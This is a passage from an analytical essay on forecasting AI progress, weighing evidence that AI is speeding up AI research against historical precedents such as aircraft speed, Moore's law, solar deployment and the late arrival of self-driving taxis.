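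The methods are less independent than the table suggests. Most start from Anthropic's data, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single source. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be a single step, several forecasts will move later together. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes them predict a later date. The forecasters warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

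### One speed-up at each company

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was only repeating OpenAI's speed-up of 2024, its acceleration was a single step.

nostalgebraist finds that both speed-ups were sudden and that progress followed a nearly straight line before and after each, whereas a feedback loop should make the line keep bending upwards. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. If agents had then doubled the pace again, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

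This reading also casts doubt on METR's baseline. According to nostalgebraist, between March 2024 and October 2025 Anthropic was still moving at its old pace, while OpenAI had mostly switched to the faster one. That would help explain why METR's figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer.

METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the pace stayed high afterwards. Cotra argues that sustaining a faster pace takes ever more research labour, so a year of continued fast progress suggests that AI was supplying some of it. But growing use of reinforcement learning could also have sustained the pace, although *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this source of speed would run out in 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic's pace drops back within the next year while its models keep improving at research, nostalgebraist's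 explanation will look stronger than METR's.

### Automated tasks and faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions whether automating research tasks would speed up progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while the available measures of scientific progress stayed level or declined. If the bottleneck lies elsewhere, AI that produces more code, papers or experiments could leave the pace of discovery almost unchanged.

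Suppose AI makes half of the work in a 100-day project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project still takes about 54 days, so it is less than twice as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the project would take 50 days.

The companies' figures show the same gap between activity and results. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not speed up as much.

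*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's November data as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large gain too.

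A flat number of experiments suggests that something other than coding, perhaps computing power, is limiting OpenAI's researchers. It doesn't show that their progress has levelled off, because they can learn more from better-chosen experiments. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than ever in the same months, although gw attributes this to a backlog of earlier human research.

METR's estimate partly addresses Narayanan's argument, since AECI measures how good the finished models are, not how many tasks went into making them. Its weakness is that it covers well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. Progress on those could double while progress on less clearly defined work barely changed.

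### The case against a self-sustaining loop

Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but he argued in his September essay that the help is too weak for progress to accelerate on its own. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress steady. Using the data he considered best, Naam calculated that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

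In terms of the model above, he thinks AI is replacing the growth in human research effort without pushing the loop past its threshold. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be the next to do so, and that the question needed better data.

METR's assessment, which appeared less than six weeks later, weakens his claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but it does not refute the argument. The pace of progress can double without the loop sustaining itself. If r is 0.5, handing research to AI could still raise the pace sharply at first, but growth would then slow, as in the second row of the table above. To distinguish this temporary speedup from a self-sustaining one, METR would have to show that the acceleration is growing, and a year of noisy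 scores is too short for that.

### Which links in the loop have evidence

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each. Davidson works at Forethought, which published the 2025 report on such a loop.

**Better models supply more research labour.** Davidson has changed his mind most about the size of this effect. Over the period METR studied, ECI scores rose by about as much as they had previously risen in two years, and he would have expected a rise of that size to add much less labour. His revised view depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

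**More labour increases the total research effort.** The evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour must have more than a negligible effect on its own. But a shortage of computing power for experiments might start to matter only when progress is several times as fast as today, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some better methods may also emerge only in larger training runs, in which case labour could not replace compute. METR did not find a bottleneck in the next 12 months, which is slight evidence against both possibilities.

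**More research effort produces better models.** This link is the closest match to the returns parameter. Davidson thinks it is a little stronger than he used to, because part of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.

The first and third links are rival explanations for the same acceleration. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much labour has to conclude that the existing labour achieved more than expected, which is also evidence for a stronger loop. This doesn't follow if some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, increased greatly. The researcher who gave hiring the most credit was describing such an increase, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge its size.

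Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that the evidence is still inconclusive. He is less confident that progress will accelerate than the AI Futures Project is. He adds that progress would become much faster if AI took over AI research completely, even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep progress accelerating after that.

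## How earlier technologies flattened or kept growing

Some technologies stopped improving, others kept improving despite decades of predictions that they would stop, and many advanced in jumps separated by long pauses. The general argument from precedent, that AI will follow an S-curve because technologies do, oversimplifies this history.

### Airspeed

The official airspeed record is a clear case of a whole field flattening. Propeller aircraft raised it from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, and jets raised it from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. A Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft*, and no aircraft has beaten that record in the fifty years since. If the record had kept growing at the same percentage rate as from 1945 to 1965, it would have reached about 11,000 km/h by 1985.

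The record covers only crewed aircraft that take off and land under their own power. Guinness World Records' *Fastest aircraft, rocket-powered* lists the X-15 at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it does not qualify because a B-52 bomber carried it into the air. In 2004 NASA flew the uncrewed X-43A at about 11,000 km/h. Its scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow, ran for about ten seconds. The flight came at the end of a seven-year programme that cost roughly $230 million.

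Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau in aircraft speed to both the limits of ramjets and a lack of buyers for anything faster. The lack of buyers is the better explanation. Ramjets did not set the limit by themselves, since according to NASA a ramjet-powered missile had flown at slightly more than Mach 5, well above the SR-71's Mach 3.2. Passengers can no longer fly as fast as they once could, because Concorde, which cruised at 2,124 km/h, retired in 2003 without a successor. AI could likewise level off below its technical limit if further ability stopped being worth the cost.

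### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. People in the industry have been announcing the end of this trend, known as Moore's law, for most of its history. In the early 1980s many engineers expected optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, to fail once features were about a micrometre wide. Manufacturers moved to shorter wavelengths and now print features tens of times smaller. When older transistor designs stopped shrinking well, they changed the transistor's materials and later its shape. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead in 2022.

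Keeping Moore's law going took a growing research workforce, as described earlier. The industry's belief in the law may also have helped. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) cites Moore's view that chip companies invested heavily because they were racing to reach the performance his law predicted.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, levelled off at a few billion in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Whether computing appears to have plateaued therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

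### Solar power and birth rates

Solar power is the standard example of a technology that kept growing despite repeated forecasts that it would level off. Astral Codex Ten relies on a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, which compares actual installations with projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook*. The post misattributes the *Outlook* to a "World Energy Organization". The projections showed yearly installations staying roughly flat, but they rose from about 17 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to 634 GW in 2025. The IEA describes its projections as scenarios based on governments' stated policies, which excuses some of the error, but readers widely used them as forecasts.

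Solar deployment no longer grows at the same rate every year, although the post, from May 2026, says it does. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, a fall of 14%. Analysts agree on the fall but not on how unusual it is. The IEA calls it the first in over a decade. The consultancy GlobalData counts it as the first since 2018 (*Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*, Power Technology, 2026), while *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2026) calls it the first in over two decades.

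The main cause is a change in Chinese policy. China used to guarantee solar producers a fixed payment, but new projects must now compete in auctions. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37%, from 383 GW to 243 GW. A curve fitted to past installations could not have predicted the policy change. The other cause, which looks more like the damping term of an S-curve, is that solar farms all produce at midday, so in several large markets each new one earns less and has to shut off more often.

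This time some forecasters who predicted a slowdown were right. *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the firm projected a fall, and that China then slowed more than it had expected. Total solar capacity is still growing quickly, but on an S-curve its inflection point is the year in which installations peak. The IEA again projects flat yearly installations, with 632 GW of new solar in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure. If the IEA is right this time, total capacity is now close to its inflection point, but one bad year is not enough evidence to tell.

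Birth rates are an example outside technology. The United Nations' demographers long assumed that fertility in every country would settle near 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. In many countries it fell well below that. According to Astral Codex Ten, the UN kept projecting that the decline would slow, but it continued at a constant rate. South Korea's rate may have begun to recover after falling to 0.72 in 2023, but Chile's and Colombia's are still declining. The UN was right that the decline must stop somewhere, but it had no mechanism to explain why it would stop at 2.1. People who expect AI to level off around human ability need to explain why it would stop there.

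Both cases come from the post's collection of failed forecasts of flattening, which also includes the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. The collection shows that experts can repeatedly predict a plateau too early, but not how often such forecasts fail, because the post did not look for ones that came true.

### Studies of many technologies

Researchers can avoid choosing convenient examples by testing forecasting methods on many technologies at once. In 2005 the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance stayed level for long periods and then rose sharply, rather than following a single S-curve. In later work, they describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, but had not reached its limit and later improved enough to regain the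 lead.

Sood and colleagues tested forecasts on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory, displays and car batteries. For each technology, they set aside the last five years of data, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest, and compared the predictions with what happened. In one model, Step And Wait, performance stays constant between sudden jumps. They also tested the assumption that performance would not change at all.

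| Forecasting method | Median error in the logarithm of performance | The same error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |

The S-curves predicted better than the exponential, but a forecast of no change did better than either. When the researchers added information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the exponential and the logistic curve did about equally well (0.30 and 0.31), and Step And Wait improved to 0.13. The average wait between jumps ranged from 15 months for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for the incandescent bulb. A five-year test favours the no-change forecast for any technology with waits that long. AI models have recently improved every few months, so the no-change result is a poor guide to AI. The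 finding about pauses is more relevant, because it means a flat year or two would be weak evidence that AI had reached a ceiling.

*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of disk drives by the Harvard management scholar Clayton Christensen, showed that individual components followed S-curves, but that these flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance out of an old component than rivals who had given up on it. Christensen suggested that progress may stall because companies expect a plateau and stop investing. There may be a parallel in AI, where OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled while Anthropic's kept falling. This suggests a problem at OpenAI rather than a limit of the method.

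The best evidence for extending trends comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which covers the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, Farmer and Lafond forecast later costs by assuming that the average yearly percentage change of the previous five years would continue. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

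If technologies usually flattened within a decade, these forecasts would have been consistently too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias for forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had much less data there. Individual forecasts could still miss badly. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

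τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the typical error, which is its square root, is five times as large.

The results also benefit from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over their full records. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out. For solar modules, which they kept, the method underestimated how fast prices would fall. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, its central forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15, but Chinese manufacturers were already selling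 modules for around $0.10 in 2024.

The two studies' conclusions about exponentials differ so much partly because one study measured performance and the other measured cost. A product can keep getting cheaper long after it stops improving. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year is therefore weak evidence about whether the best scores will keep rising.

### Choosing the class and the unit

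Precedent suggests different futures for AI depending on the reference class, the set of past cases AI is compared with. Computer hardware suggests decades of rapid improvement. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, compared with 5–10% for most chemicals. Aviation suggests a plateau after half a century, and nuclear power suggests that a promising technology may never get cheap.

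AI may not belong to any of these classes. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by about 57% a year. By comparison, a 13-fold fall in a year is a drop of 92%. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had more erratic trends, which is a reason to put wider error margins on AI forecasts in both directions.

Whether progress appears to flatten also depends on whether we look at a single method or a whole field. Single methods have usually flattened, as piston engines, incandescent bulbs and ferrite disk-drive heads did when they reached their limits. The record for whole fields is mixed. Lighting kept advancing because LEDs replaced incandescent bulbs, and computing kept advancing after clock speeds stalled.

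Fields can run out of new methods, too. The price of nails in the United States fell roughly tenfold between the late 1700s and the mid-twentieth century, as factories replaced blacksmiths and wire nails replaced cut ones. No comparable method followed, and the price then rose.

### A default rule based on age

For people who find all such comparisons unconvincing, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten offers what he calls Lindy's Law, the rule mentioned earlier that an unexplained trend should last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993. He traced the idea to a 1969 visit to the Berlin Wall, according to Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was then eight years old and stood for another twenty.

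The calculation assumes that the observer meets the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more only if this fraction is at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7, which gives him a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years.

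Other starting dates are just as defensible. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which convinced many researchers to adopt the approach. In 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

| Start of the trend | Years elapsed by 2026 | Even chance of lasting until | Chance of ending within two years | The same chance if the rule is about the mean |
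|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 2040 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2019 | 7 | 2033 | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 | 2028 | 50% | 75% |

The last column reflects an ambiguity in the rule. Alexander says that a process continues about as long again "on average", but his 22% is correct only if "average" means the median. Under his formula the mean remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that lifetimes follow a power law if the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If the two are equal, a process of age T has a (T/(T + t))² chance of lasting t more years. For a trend that started in 2019, the chance of lasting two more years is 60%, so the chance of it ending within two years is about 40%, nearly double Alexander's 22%.

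The later start may be the right one, because Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend will next change shape, counting from its last change. Epoch AI dated a speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, and METR dated another, on Anthropic's index, to October 2025. Counting from October 2025 gives a more than 60% chance that the trend changes within two years. That change could be another speed-up, so this is not the probability of a plateau.

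Even with an agreed starting date, the rule gives a wide range of outcomes. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 90% runs from about four more months to 133 more years.

### Objections to the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the reasoning behind the rule in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that an observer may arrive at a random moment but denies that this justifies any prediction once the observer knows the trend's age. Suppose every trend lasts exactly ten years. Half the people who arrive at random moments will see the trend last at least as long again, as the rule predicts, but that half consists of everyone who arrives in the first five years. For a trend that is nine years old, the rule gives a 90% chance of at least one more year and an even chance of at least nine more, although only one year remains.

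Forecasting from a trend's age also requires knowing how the lifetimes of such trends are distributed. The rule works if they follow the right power law, with no typical lifetime. Alexander admits he doesn't know what such a distribution would mean for AI. Finding out would require a reference class, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

People also don't ask when a trend will end at random moments in its life. A trend that ends after a year rarely attracts forecasters, and AI attracted them because it had already been growing for years. Suppose the number of people asking doubles every year until the trend ends. About three quarters of them will then be asking in its last two years, so someone picked at random from this group should put the chance of an end within two years at 75%, whatever the trend's age. The doubling rate is invented, so this figure is no more reliable than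 the 22%, but it shows how much the answer depends on assuming a random moment.

The most practical objection to the rule is that we know something about what drives AI progress. Alexander agrees, and says that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. He uses the rule to challenge people who are sure that AI will soon flatten but can't describe what will stop it. It equally challenges people who are sure that growth will continue for decades. For the next two years, though, forecasters have better evidence than the trend's age. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so forecasters can already estimate much of the computing power that developers will have in 2028.

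## Self-driving cars and the record of AI predictions

Another version of the argument from precedent is that AI developers have often promised breakthroughs that came late or never, so their current promises should be trusted less. Self-driving cars are the usual example because company leaders gave dates for their promises.

### What company leaders promised

In September 2012 the governor of California signed a law to regulate self-driving cars on the state's roads. Google said that its dozen or so cars had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident. Its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that such cars could be safe to use on public streets within five years, according to The World (2016). MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that he also expected them to be commercially available within a decade.

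| Promise | Made | Due | Situation at the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: cars safe to use on public streets | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had just begun tests with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Google: commercially available | 2012 | 2022 | Waymo sold driverless taxi rides around Phoenix, and Cruise in San Francisco |
| Tesla: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human control | 2016 | 2017 | No such drive |
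| Ford: driverless cars in large numbers for ride-hailing | 2016 | 2021 | No driverless service |
| Lyft: most rides in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Human drivers gave nearly all rides |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Postponed; its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | None |

Brin's ten-year forecast was the most accurate, though for taxis rather than the privately owned cars most people had in mind. By 2022 the public could pay for a driverless taxi ride in parts of a few cities, but nobody could buy a car that made whole journeys on its own.

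Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that none has come true, even late. He is a strict judge, and when he scores his own predictions, he does not count a taxi as driverless if a remote human can help it.

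### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as its next locations, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

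Waymo's competitors are much smaller. Tesla started a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. By November 2026 it ran cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but as of October those cars had driven only about 3.3 million miles in total, less than the 4 million-plus miles Waymo drives every week. General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024, about a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit.

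California publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at the previous peak in April. Rides had fallen over the summer, after safety incidents led Waymo to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger. Waymo is probably far from profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

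The safety figures are much better than the financial ones. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 such crashes instead of an expected 58. Because three is a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, a figure based on many more cases.

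Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

Human staff also help the cars, so Waymo's safety record is the result of both. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. In January he wrote that people believed the cars needed remote help every few miles. In the California data, the rate is much lower, at about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles, although the regulator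 counts stops and may miss advice given to a moving car.

### Why a demonstration comes years before a service

A demonstration only has to work on typical roads for an hour, while a taxi service has to work millions of times, including on unusual roads. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles on average. It would complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about 90% of the time, but a fleet of the same cars driving 4 million miles a week would make 40,000 such mistakes a week.

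Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. A self-driving car that makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles can complete a successful demonstration, but developers would have to halve its error rate nearly 16 times to make it as safe as a human driver. At one halving a year, that would take about 16 years. In the tenth year, the car would make a dangerous mistake only once every 100,000 miles or so, and hardly any passenger would ever notice a fault, but it would still be almost 50 times as dangerous as a human driver. Developers could therefore make exponential progress for years without having a service to offer.

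The remaining errors come from situations that few engineers would think to test. In November 2025 Brooks watched an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back on his steep street. He blocked it on foot three times before the car turned around, probably on instructions from a remote human.

Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

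Developers also have to establish that the error rate is low, which takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy institute RAND, calculated how much. If a car has driven n miles without a failure, we can be confident at level C that its failure rate per mile is below F once

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than F per mile, a fleet must drive n miles without a failure, where n is about 3/F. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table applies the formula to other outcomes and gives the time Waymo's present fleet would need.

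| What the miles would show, at 95% confidence | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human, if no injuries occur | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Serious-crash rate no worse than human in Waymo's cities, if none occur | 21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Death rate no worse than human, if no deaths occur | 1.09 | 275 million | 16 months |
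| Death rate measured to within 20% | 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 42 years |

These figures are lower bounds. One death would raise the third from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and miles driven with old software are, strictly speaking, weak evidence about a new version.

Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, too few even for the first row of the table. The 300,000 miles without an accident in 2012 were even weaker evidence. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, so an average person has a 57% chance of driving 300,000 miles without one. Google's cars also had trained people at the wheel, ready to take over. When Brin named his dates, nobody could have worked out how far the cars were from human safety on serious crashes.

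### Rodney Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025 |
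| Electric cars reach 30% of car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No robot has reliably demonstrated even one |

In summer 2026 Brooks declared the first of these correct early, after relaxing his definition to allow remote help. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo expanded faster than he expected, but adding all 15 cities on its list would bring it to only 30, so his prediction still looks safe.

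The second prediction is harder to defend. Brooks concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like what he described, eight years before the date he predicted. He doesn't count it as a miss, because humans help the cars and the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would. His reasoning is consistent with what he meant in 2018, but passengers who ride without a driver may still count the prediction as a miss.

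A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. If electric cars never reach 30% of sales, Brooks will still have been right that they would not do so before 2027, even though he says he was much too optimistic. His scorecard is therefore good evidence that enthusiasts' dates were too early, but little evidence of how late things will be or whether they will happen.

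His record is weaker on AI methods than on machines in the physical world. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. But language models are themselves deep neural networks, as he explains. The excitement came when he predicted, but it came from deep learning rather than something beyond it.

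Brooks says people mistakenly assume that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. His best predictions are about deployment, which is slower than people might expect from watching demonstrations.

### What lateness is evidence of

Self-driving cars arrived later than predicted, but no one has found a limit to how good they can become. In 2012, Brin predicted that they would be safe for use on public streets in five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so the wait was 1.6 times as long as he predicted. Tesla promised a million robotaxis within about a year, and the wait is already more than seven times that long. Each ratio comes from one example and could be used to correct a predicted date, but neither gives any information about the highest level the technology can reach.

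Evidence of a ceiling would be an error rate that stopped falling before the cars were good enough. Recent evidence suggests that the rate is still falling. Waymo's collision rate in California, which counts even the slightest contact, was 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures from the regulator. Ride numbers are a poor substitute for this measure because they also depend on permits, fleet size and demand.

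Sceptics have a stronger argument about what companies delivered. The original promise was a car that people could own and send anywhere. Companies delivered taxis that work in selected areas with remote staff on call, and Brooks notes that no company claims to have a car that can drive everywhere without help. If the error rate levels off before such a car exists, driving will be an example of AI progress hitting a ceiling after all. In the meantime, this record is a reason to expect AI products to do less than promised, as well as to arrive later. For example, a company that promises an AI employee may deliver, on time, an AI that does most of the job and calls a person for the rest.

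### Which AI tasks resemble driving

Several features of driving delay the deployment of self-driving cars. Mistakes can kill, rare situations account for much of the danger, the car's physical actions can't be undone, and regulators grant permission area by area. Robots that lift elderly people out of bed share all of these features, and so does much of medicine. An AI agent with unsupervised control of a bank's payments doesn't act physically, but rare situations still account for much of the danger, and a wrong payment can be hard to reverse.

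Mathematical proof has almost none of them. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts and a proof checker rejects all the wrong ones, it has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 300 attempts, by the same formula that Kalra and Paddock used for failures. A 1% success rate is therefore enough to prove a new theorem, whereas a car would be useless even if it handled 99% of junctions correctly. Much programming is closer to proof than to driving, because developers can run tests and discard failed attempts before anyone depends on the code.

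Long projects fall somewhere in between. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that a task of many months is often a bundle of shorter ones, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. People could also check the pieces as they are finished. She doubts that splitting up projects will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

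The late arrival of self-driving cars is therefore a reason to discount forecasts heavily for AI that acts alone where errors are dangerous, but only slightly for AI whose work people can easily check. For example, it is weak evidence against a forecast about AI in mathematics.

### Optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

AI's founders made some forecasts that were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which they still can't do in 2026.

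Measured the same way as the car forecasts, the chess forecast was right about the outcome but wrong about the date by a factor of four. A sceptic who concluded in 1970 that computers would never play better than people would have made the larger error. Simon's second forecast remains open. It shows how little the founders of a field can know about the hardest part of their problem, but we can't infer from it whether today's forecasters are in the same position.

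### Walls that did not hold

Sceptics have also been wrong. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, from November 2024, credits him with coining the phrase. His forecast about deep learning failed. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later and its first reasoning model the year after that, and both were deep neural networks.

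Marcus's narrower claim, that larger networks alone would not reason reliably, has held up better. He wanted to combine them with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic. Much of the later progress did need more than size, including training on checked answers and tools for running code. But the essay gave no deadline or measure for testing its claim, so his supporters can keep saying that the wall is further ahead.

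The late-2024 reports of a slowdown were more specific. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

These reports described OpenAI's stalled pretraining well, but it was wrong to read them as evidence of a general slowdown in AI, because reasoning models were already raising scores faster than before. At the time, Obsolete suggested that returns to pretraining were flattening, but it pointed to OpenAI's o1 as a possible way around the problem and declined to bet against further progress. It expected slower progress than in the previous dozen years, but progress on the main capability indexes has been faster.

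### Forecasters who were too cautious

Careful numerical forecasts have recently tended to be too low for AI test scores. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%.

Cotra has published a similar mistaken forecast. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

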